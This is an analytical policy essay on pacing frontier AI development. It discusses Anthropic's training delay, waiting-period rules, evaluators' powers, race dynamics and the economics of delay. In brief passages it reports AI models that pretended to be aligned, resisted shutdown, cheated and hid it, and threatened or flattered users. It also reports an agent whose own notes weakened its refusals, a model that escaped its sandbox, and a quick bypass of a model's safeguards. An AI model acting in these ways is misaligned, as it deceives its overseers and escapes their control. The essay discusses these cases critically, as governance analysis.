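Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily, though Amodei describes them as experiments and not permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO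 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the training delay, which helped the company move staff into security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, accepts that there probably was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

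### What a waiting period would do

A laboratory doesn't stop work during a waiting period, because it can go on using its older models. The wait costs it only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If the new model makes research *a* times as fast, *W* days of work with the old model are worth *W*/*a* days with the new one, so the next model arrives later by

*W*(1 − 1/*a*) days.

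If each model helps to build the next, the wait also limits how many generations there can be in a year, even if the rest of the work takes no time.

| Waiting period | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research 10 times as fast | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 13 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 20 days | 54 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 30 days | 81 days | 4 |

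The best argument for a wait is that it slows research little while AI speeds it up only modestly, and takes full effect when a self-improvement loop begins to run away. Judging by the same table, Anthropic's 14-day wait looks more like practice than a real limit. Even if a new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose only a week of progress by waiting. The wait would also allow up to 26 generations a year, far too many for people to study properly.

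annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a legal wait might operate. The developer would compute a hash of each saved version, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and file it with an auditor. Nobody in the company could use that version for anything but safety tests until a fixed number of days later. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have faults that take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

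A company might try to avoid the rule by improving its model in many steps, each too small to count as significantly more capable. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing every version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. annawang would also let developers keep training a version's weights during the wait, because blocking that would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

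A rule based on hashes would still miss changes to an agent's memory, instructions and tools, because those changes don't alter the weights. In Shao and colleagues' study, a coding agent's own notes weakened its refusals, but its hash would have stayed the same. A law on waiting periods therefore needs to cover memory, instructions and tools as well, at least where an agent uses them to do AI research.

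The wait also achieves nothing if the company doesn't use it well. A regulator would have to decide which tests must happen in those 60 or 90 days, and what result would extend the wait.

### Who benefits, and who checks the regulator?

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. The MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, likewise accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation while weakening its own pledges.

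In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype and regulatory capture. His plan exempts smaller companies, and he opposes a single weak federal standard and protection from lawsuits, both of which a self-interested incumbent would usually want. These points weaken the charge of regulatory capture but don't refute it, because a new company that reached the frontier would face the whole cost of compliance at once, whereas Anthropic already employs the people it needs to comply and has run trial versions of several of the rules.

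Other critics think the plan requires too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the need to choose the right waiting period, but somebody would still have to decide which systems it covered.

Le Pogam's second objection is harder to answer. He says that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Events in 2026 give this some weight. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline gave no detailed reasons, and after the government's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, a judge found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Regulators may also lack stability. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal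 body that tests frontier models, resigned in July after three months in the job.

Legislators can limit a regulator's shutdown power without removing it. They could require the regulator to publish its thresholds for ordering a shutdown, give written reasons, and allow a quick appeal to a court. They could also make each order expire unless the regulator renews it with evidence. Some evidence would have to stay secret for security reasons, but judges already handle secret evidence in other national-security cases.

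### What boards and evaluators can see and stop

A company's ethics board usually sees only what management shows it and can stop a project only if management agrees. In 2022, for example, the board at Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a trial of drones armed with them, but the company later announced plans for such drones. Nine of the board's members resigned and Axon then paused the project, so the board's influence came mostly from the resignations.

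Formal power doesn't guarantee control either. OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

A board also cannot review every version of a product that changes daily. It would do better to approve the tests and the limits on how the product can change, see the failures, and require management to get its consent before widening those limits.

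Embedded evaluators can see far more. They exist partly because of a problem Amodei acknowledged in September, when he wrote of his company's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a report's length is a poor guide to its completeness. With embedded access, METR's staff found in their study that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic could still redact the evidence, and METR could not stop anything.

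Even embedded evaluators see less than employees do because, as Mowshowitz notes, companies have trade secrets to protect. Testers who aren't embedded are in an even weaker position. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal way around them in six hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the Institute could not verify the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, and had no obligation to listen to the Institute.

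| Body | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company ethics board | Usually what management shows it | Usually nothing, though its members can resign in public |
| Invited outside testers | The versions that the company lends them | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators under a voluntary agreement | Staff, models and internal data, within agreed limits | Nothing directly, though they can publish what the company doesn't redact |
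| Government evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | Models before internal or external use | Release, through the Commerce Secretary |

Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that could later hire them or fund their work. The AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks claims that several safety groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but felt unable to sign it for fear of losing relationships or funding. Hashim describes outside experts steadily moving into the laboratories, where an entry-level research economist can earn nearly three times a professor's salary.

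Amodei's comparison with bank supervision suggests a remedy. Bank examiners work inside banks but answer to a regulator that can give a bank orders, and the bank can't dismiss the examiners. The White House has given frontier AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so each company will choose its own.

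## Should it be built, and should it be sold?

The case for building and selling a product that learns within fixed limits is fairly strong, because the builder can test the limits and a bad version does limited damage. The case for a system that designs its own successors without people is weak at present, and most of the companies working towards one say they want conditions on it. People mostly disagree about how much safer a delay would make such a system, and whether someone less careful would use the delay to get ahead.

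### The case for building it

Jeff Clune, one of the computer scientists behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says he has lost sleep over the dangers and gives three reasons for going ahead.

His first reason is that AI could end suffering. People are losing children to leukaemia and parents to Alzheimer's disease, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without ruining ecosystems, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He also believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. Finally, he thinks the same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built programs that search leading models for surprising abilities and failures,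 which developers can then fix.

The benefits would be enormous if they came, but Clune gives no estimate of the risk, so nobody can check his judgement that they outweigh it. Very capable AI in general would bring the same benefits, so a slower route that kept people in charge of the research might also deliver them, but later. His safety programs are useful now and don't need a system that builds its own successor. His main remaining argument for working on self-improvement in particular is that it is inevitable.

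Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta's AI research laboratory, hope for similar benefits. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they argue that people and AI doing research together would achieve them faster and more safely than autonomous self-improvement. They expect a joint team to find the next big advance sooner because people and models are currently good at different parts of research. People could also correct the team's direction at every step, whereas an autonomous system with the goal of "solving AI" might ignore what people need.

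Weston and Foerster want developers to train models specifically to help people do research, including choosing problems, designing experiments and analysing errors. They propose building tests of these skills and training models to pass them. Developers used the same approach with coding, which is partly why models became good at it.

Anthropic's tests give this some support, since the judge usually preferred the researcher's next step to Claude's when the researcher had chosen well. But Weston and Foerster report no experiment comparing a joint team with an autonomous system, and their argument about speed will weaken as models improve. Once people mostly slow the work down, a company that keeps them involved for safety will fall behind one that doesn't. Weston and Foerster also expect joint research to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, so somebody would still have to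 decide whether to allow that.

OpenAI moved towards this position in June 2026. Its earlier goal was a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, describe a "tandem" of people and machines. In September OpenAI still gave March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher, so it isn't clear how much the new language changes in practice.

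### Building it at a pace that safety can match

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could catch up. It expects it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because it would change which company led without starting a wider discussion about what to do.

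That autumn, around the time Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US laboratories, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If he is right, a single laboratory can wait for weeks, but not years, without losing its place.

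A joint pause is much harder to arrange. Laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, check that the others had stopped, and agree on what would end the pause and who would decide. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, similarly points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in companies that let them in.

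Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the relevant dangers. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, doubts the commitment. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, it warns readers not to mistake vague talk of an option for a promise, when Anthropic speaks much more clearly about pursuing recursive self-improvement. It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark telling an interviewer that the company will keep building. A reply on the LessWrong version of the post gives more of his answer, in which he compares the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, and says that people will surely want the option of a brake at some point. The fuller quotation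 is fairer to Clark, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to using a brake.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his five principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. The statement calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes two restrictions. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

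The first restriction goes further than most developers' safety plans because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman support it because they think people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admits that this is "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

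To set the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N to the *N* tokens that actually appear in a test passage, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to improve by luck, but results are comparable only if everyone uses the same passages and allows for differences in how models divide text into tokens. A more serious problem for self-optimising systems is that an agent can become far more capable by rewriting its tools or memory without changing the perplexity of the model inside it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and published its perplexity results on the same day as OpenAI,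 also thinks the measure isn't enough by itself, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment, and say that OpenAI's September pause hurt its competitive position. The commitment is welcome but hard to enforce, because they don't say who would decide whether a planned system endangered human control, and a company that wanted to continue could conclude that its own system didn't.

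### The case against building it

Suleyman says people shouldn't build a system they can't reliably align. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and think nobody can meet this condition with today's methods. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, an online companion to their book, they recommend against "this entire AI paradigm" because developers grow neural networks while understanding almost nothing about what happens inside them. They see no reason in principle why people couldn't align a superintelligence, but they think it would take much deeper understanding and different tools.

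Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the common argument that researchers have to build advanced AI to learn how to align it. Existing models have threatened users, flattered them, and cheated and tried to hide it. In tests, models have pretended to be aligned and resisted being shut down, and nobody knows exactly why models do these things. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is enough to keep researchers busy for decades, and that anyone who built AI to study alignment has therefore succeeded and can stop building it.

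Amodei starts from nearly the same premise. If we still have so much to learn from today's models, it seems odd to build more capable ones first. He continues partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and he promises to stop if he ever changes his mind. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

A better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that some faults appear only in more capable models. OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox on a task where earlier models had given up, so nobody could have found this fault by studying those earlier models. But if so, every new model may also have faults that nobody has studied, which is a good reason to leave time between models.

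Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) takes a narrower position. It opposes AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and favours powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. On this view, an assistant that can pay only approved suppliers would be acceptable, but a fully automated AI researcher wouldn't. But the same model can run both, depending on its scaffold, so a law based on this distinction would have to cover how people use models as well as which ones they train.

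### Doubts about the alarm

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Anthropic's warning was a "bait and switch". Futurism quotes him as saying that the company frightened people about a loss of control when it had shown "just faster coding — entirely under human control". Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic didn't separate the gains due to the self-improvement loop from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led research.

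METR's October study has since supplied some of the missing evidence. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though mainly to AI that researchers used as an assistant. So Marcus was right that Anthropic hadn't shown an autonomous loop, but wrong if he meant that faster coding changes little.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of policy scholars, challenges a later step in the argument, the claim that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Anthropic accepts part of this, pointing out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. Such limits would slow the benefits and some of the dangers, but they would do less to slow a cyberattack, which needs only computers.

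David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, is more suspicious of the companies than of the technology. In May 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate worry but said it was "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also fears that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a being with moral status that is free to reject human instructions.

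When Anthropic called for an option to pause, Sacks accused it, in a post quoted by Outlook Business, of racing ahead while asking the government to "save us from... you". By September he was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and he wanted product liability, not official approval, to discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He has also attacked a proposed legal threshold of about a hundredth of the computing behind the leading models because the costs could fall on smaller developers (EconoTimes, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

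His challenge to slow down first is fair, and Anthropic has partly met it by delaying its next model. Amodei answers the rest of the challenge by arguing that only a law can bind everyone, because a voluntary promise fails if even one company ignores it.

Marcus suspected that Anthropic didn't plan to pause and was promoting the idea to help its stock-market listing. A company selling shares does gain from making its product sound powerful, but that doesn't make its claims false. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the company's acceleration. If Marcus were right, we would expect the report to have overstated it.

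### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks technology tends to develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation changes what is profitable. Anthropic also says recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable. Even if someone is bound to build it eventually, it matters whether they do so in two years or twenty, and how carefully.

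The belief can also make itself true. If five laboratories each go ahead only because they expect the other four to, all five will build a system that none of them wanted. The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads. It has two competitors and four possible outcomes:

- both pause
- both race
- both would rather pause, but neither trusts the other to
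- the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it

The outcome depends on the gap between the two players, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. In the fourth case, the follower stops once it takes the danger seriously enough, rather than when it runs short of chips. If this is right, sharing evidence of danger with rivals could do more to stop them than Amodei's export controls. But the model has only two players, and real governments may not weigh gains against risks so neatly.

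Suppose that the technology really is coming. A careful builder should still join the race only if doing so lowers the total risk. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if the builder stays out. If it joins, it gets there first with probability *q*, and the risk is then *s*. Otherwise a rival gets there first, with a risk of *r*′, which may differ from *r* because the new competitor has changed how the rivals behave. Joining reduces the risk only if

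*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*′ < *r*.

For example, take a risk of 20% without the builder, a one-in-four chance that it wins, and a risk of 10% if it does.

| How joining affects the rivals | Rivals' risk (*r*′) | Total risk | Should it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copy its safety practices | 16% | 14.5% | Yes |
| They hurry a little | 22% | 19% | Yes, but it gains little |
| They hurry more | 24% | 20.5% | No |

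The builder's own standards are the same in every row, so a builder can't justify joining just by being more careful than its rivals.

Amodei claims that Anthropic's case is like the first row. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that a leading company has the most influence and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race for superintelligence as well as for safety.

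Anthropic's claim to have lowered the total risk is plausible but untested, because nobody can observe how the other laboratories would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed. The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators but also competes with Anthropic on every new model. The same uncertainty applies to Clune's new company, which has had less time to influence anyone.

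### When one mistaken builder is enough

Several builders who all want to do the right thing can still produce a bad result if any one of them could cause the harm by acting alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten builders could each make the same system, and it would be harmful. Each studies it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one builds it. With twenty builders, that chance rises to 88%. To lower it to 10% with ten builders, each would need an error rate of about 1%.

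The builder that goes ahead is the one with the lowest estimate of the danger. If the true risk is 10% and ten builders' estimates typically miss by about five percentage points in either direction, the lowest will usually be around 2%. A builder that is more optimistic than equally well-informed rivals should therefore suspect that it has underestimated the risk.

Real laboratories don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the 65% would fall to 10%, but a second opinion from a rival wouldn't catch any of those mistakes.

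One remedy is to require agreement among the builders. If six of the ten had to approve the system, and their errors were independent, they would wrongly approve it only about once in 7,000 cases. Requiring all ten to agree would often block beneficial systems. If each builder has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial system dangerous, at least one of them will veto it 65% of the time. An easier first step is for builders to pool their evidence before anyone decides, though they may be reluctant to share results that help their competitors.

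### How long is it worth waiting?

Waiting is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*,

where Δ*p* is how much the delay reduces the chance of disaster, *L* is the loss if disaster happens, and *B* is the benefit that people miss while they wait.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, and that a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive. A year's delay would then lead to 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by 8 billion). The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions, most of which are invented.

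| Assumption | Lives lost by waiting a year | Lives lost in a disaster | Reduction in risk that justifies the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefits, everyone dies | 20 million | 8 billion | 0.25 points |
| Small benefits, everyone dies | 2 million | 8 billion | 0.025 points |
| Large benefits, limited disaster | 20 million | 100 million | 20 points |
| Large benefits, and a trillion future lives also count | 20 million | About 1 trillion | 0.002 points |

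Clune and Yudkowsky could agree on every number in the first row and still disagree about waiting. If Clune is right that others will build the system anyway, one careful company's delay may not reduce the risk, and could increase it by letting a careless rival build the system first. Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop, so under their proposal no rival would overtake a company that waited. Amodei's position is between these, since he expects a coordinated delay to reduce the risk a lot and waiting alone to reduce it much less. A sceptic might put the whole risk at 0.1%, in which case a delay can't reduce it by 0.25 percentage points and is never worthwhile on the first row's figures.

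People who wait a year must then decide whether to wait another. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety research halves it every year. The yearly reductions are 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63, 0.31 and 0.16 percentage points. On the first row's figures, only the first five are large enough to justify another year's delay, so people should wait five years and then build, with a remaining risk of about 0.3%. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should wait 14 years and accept a remaining risk of 2.3%. Slower progress makes the best delay longer here, but waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress, so the case for waiting depends heavily on whether researchers can learn enough from existing models.

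The calculation leaves out who would be harmed by waiting. Most of the harm would fall on people who are ill now, and nobody has asked them. It also leaves out other disasters that AI might prevent. If AI removed a 0.1% yearly risk of a pandemic or war that would kill everyone, the threshold in the first row would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 points. None of the inputs is well known, so the formula is more useful for finding out where two people disagree than for choosing a date.

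### What competition rewards

Suppose a year's delay would cost a company $50 billion in profit, and the company is worth $1 trillion, the most its owners could lose. On money alone, the owners should wait only if the delay lowers the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points, twenty times the threshold in the first row above. Founders and staff also care about their own lives and other people's, so the real difference is smaller. But even a company that estimated the risk honestly would have a financial reason not to wait long enough.

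A passage quoted by Simon Willison, apparently from Anthropic, shows the attraction of self-improvement. It describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train the same model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing do the work of 100. The gains multiply, so adding a twofold multiplier makes the total eightfold. According to the passage, these discoveries give the company an advantage that is hard to copy, and Claude will eventually find them entirely on its own. Finding efficiencies is a large part of building a successor, though not all of it, so the company profits from steps towards the full loop that Amodei warns against.

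Anthropic also gives something up by being cautious. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that, before its shares began trading in November, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster. Their reaction to a delay long enough for the company to lose its lead would be more informative.

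### Selling it is a separate decision

A builder that makes a system must still decide whether to sell it. Selling it brings in revenue, spreads the benefits beyond the builder's staff, and reveals faults that testing misses. In the spring of 2026, Altman called OpenAI's old practice of withholding models that might be dangerous a "misplaced worry" and said the company would release its systems and learn from their use (Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*), but by September it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

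Customer use can reveal rare faults much sooner than the builder's own use. If a fault occurs once in a million tasks and the builder's staff run 10,000 tasks a day, they will wait about 100 days on average to see it once. A product that handles 100 million tasks a day will produce about 100 cases a day. But customers suffer the harm, and the builder learns from it only if somebody notices and reports it.

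Selling the system also creates pressure to update it quickly, because customers complain and rivals improve. Some updates will be safety repairs, but others will go out before testing is finished, and the system itself may propose many of them. A builder can relieve some of this pressure by promising customers a slow, predictable schedule for everything except safety repairs.

How much a builder achieves by not selling depends on what it has built.

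| | Product that learns within fixed limits | System that helps to build its successors |
|---|---|---|
| What sale adds to the risk | More copies, misuse, and hurried updates | The same, and more groups able to build successors |
| What refusing to sell achieves | Prevents most of the harm, because customers are the main users | Leaves the builder's own loop running |
| Who has the system if nobody sells it | Hardly anyone, and little is lost | The builder, which may gain a great deal of power |

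Nearly all the benefit and harm of the learning product would come from selling it, so the important decision is whether to sell it. Most of the people quoted above warn about superintelligence or AI that builds its successors, and would have little reason to object to a well-tested invoice assistant. Its builder should still ask whether the revenue funds something more dangerous. A small company that rents its model from a frontier laboratory helps fund that laboratory's next model, although the contribution may be tiny.

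A laboratory can stop selling a system that builds its own successors and still use it to develop AI faster. Anthropic's pause on general releases, for example, doesn't stop it from using a new model for research once its 14-day wait is over. The public then loses the benefits and most of its chance to discover what the models can do, while the company keeps the advantage. Amodei himself thinks no company can safely have full control of powerful AI. A company that withholds such a system therefore needs outside evaluators even more than one that sells it.

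Selling it widely spreads that power but brings back the unilateralist's curse. If 100 customers could each use the system to build a dangerous successor, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would build it is about 63%. A laboratory could sell general access but block customers from using the system for AI research, much as OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group. But this restriction would also protect the laboratory from competitors, so someone outside the laboratory should decide who gets access.
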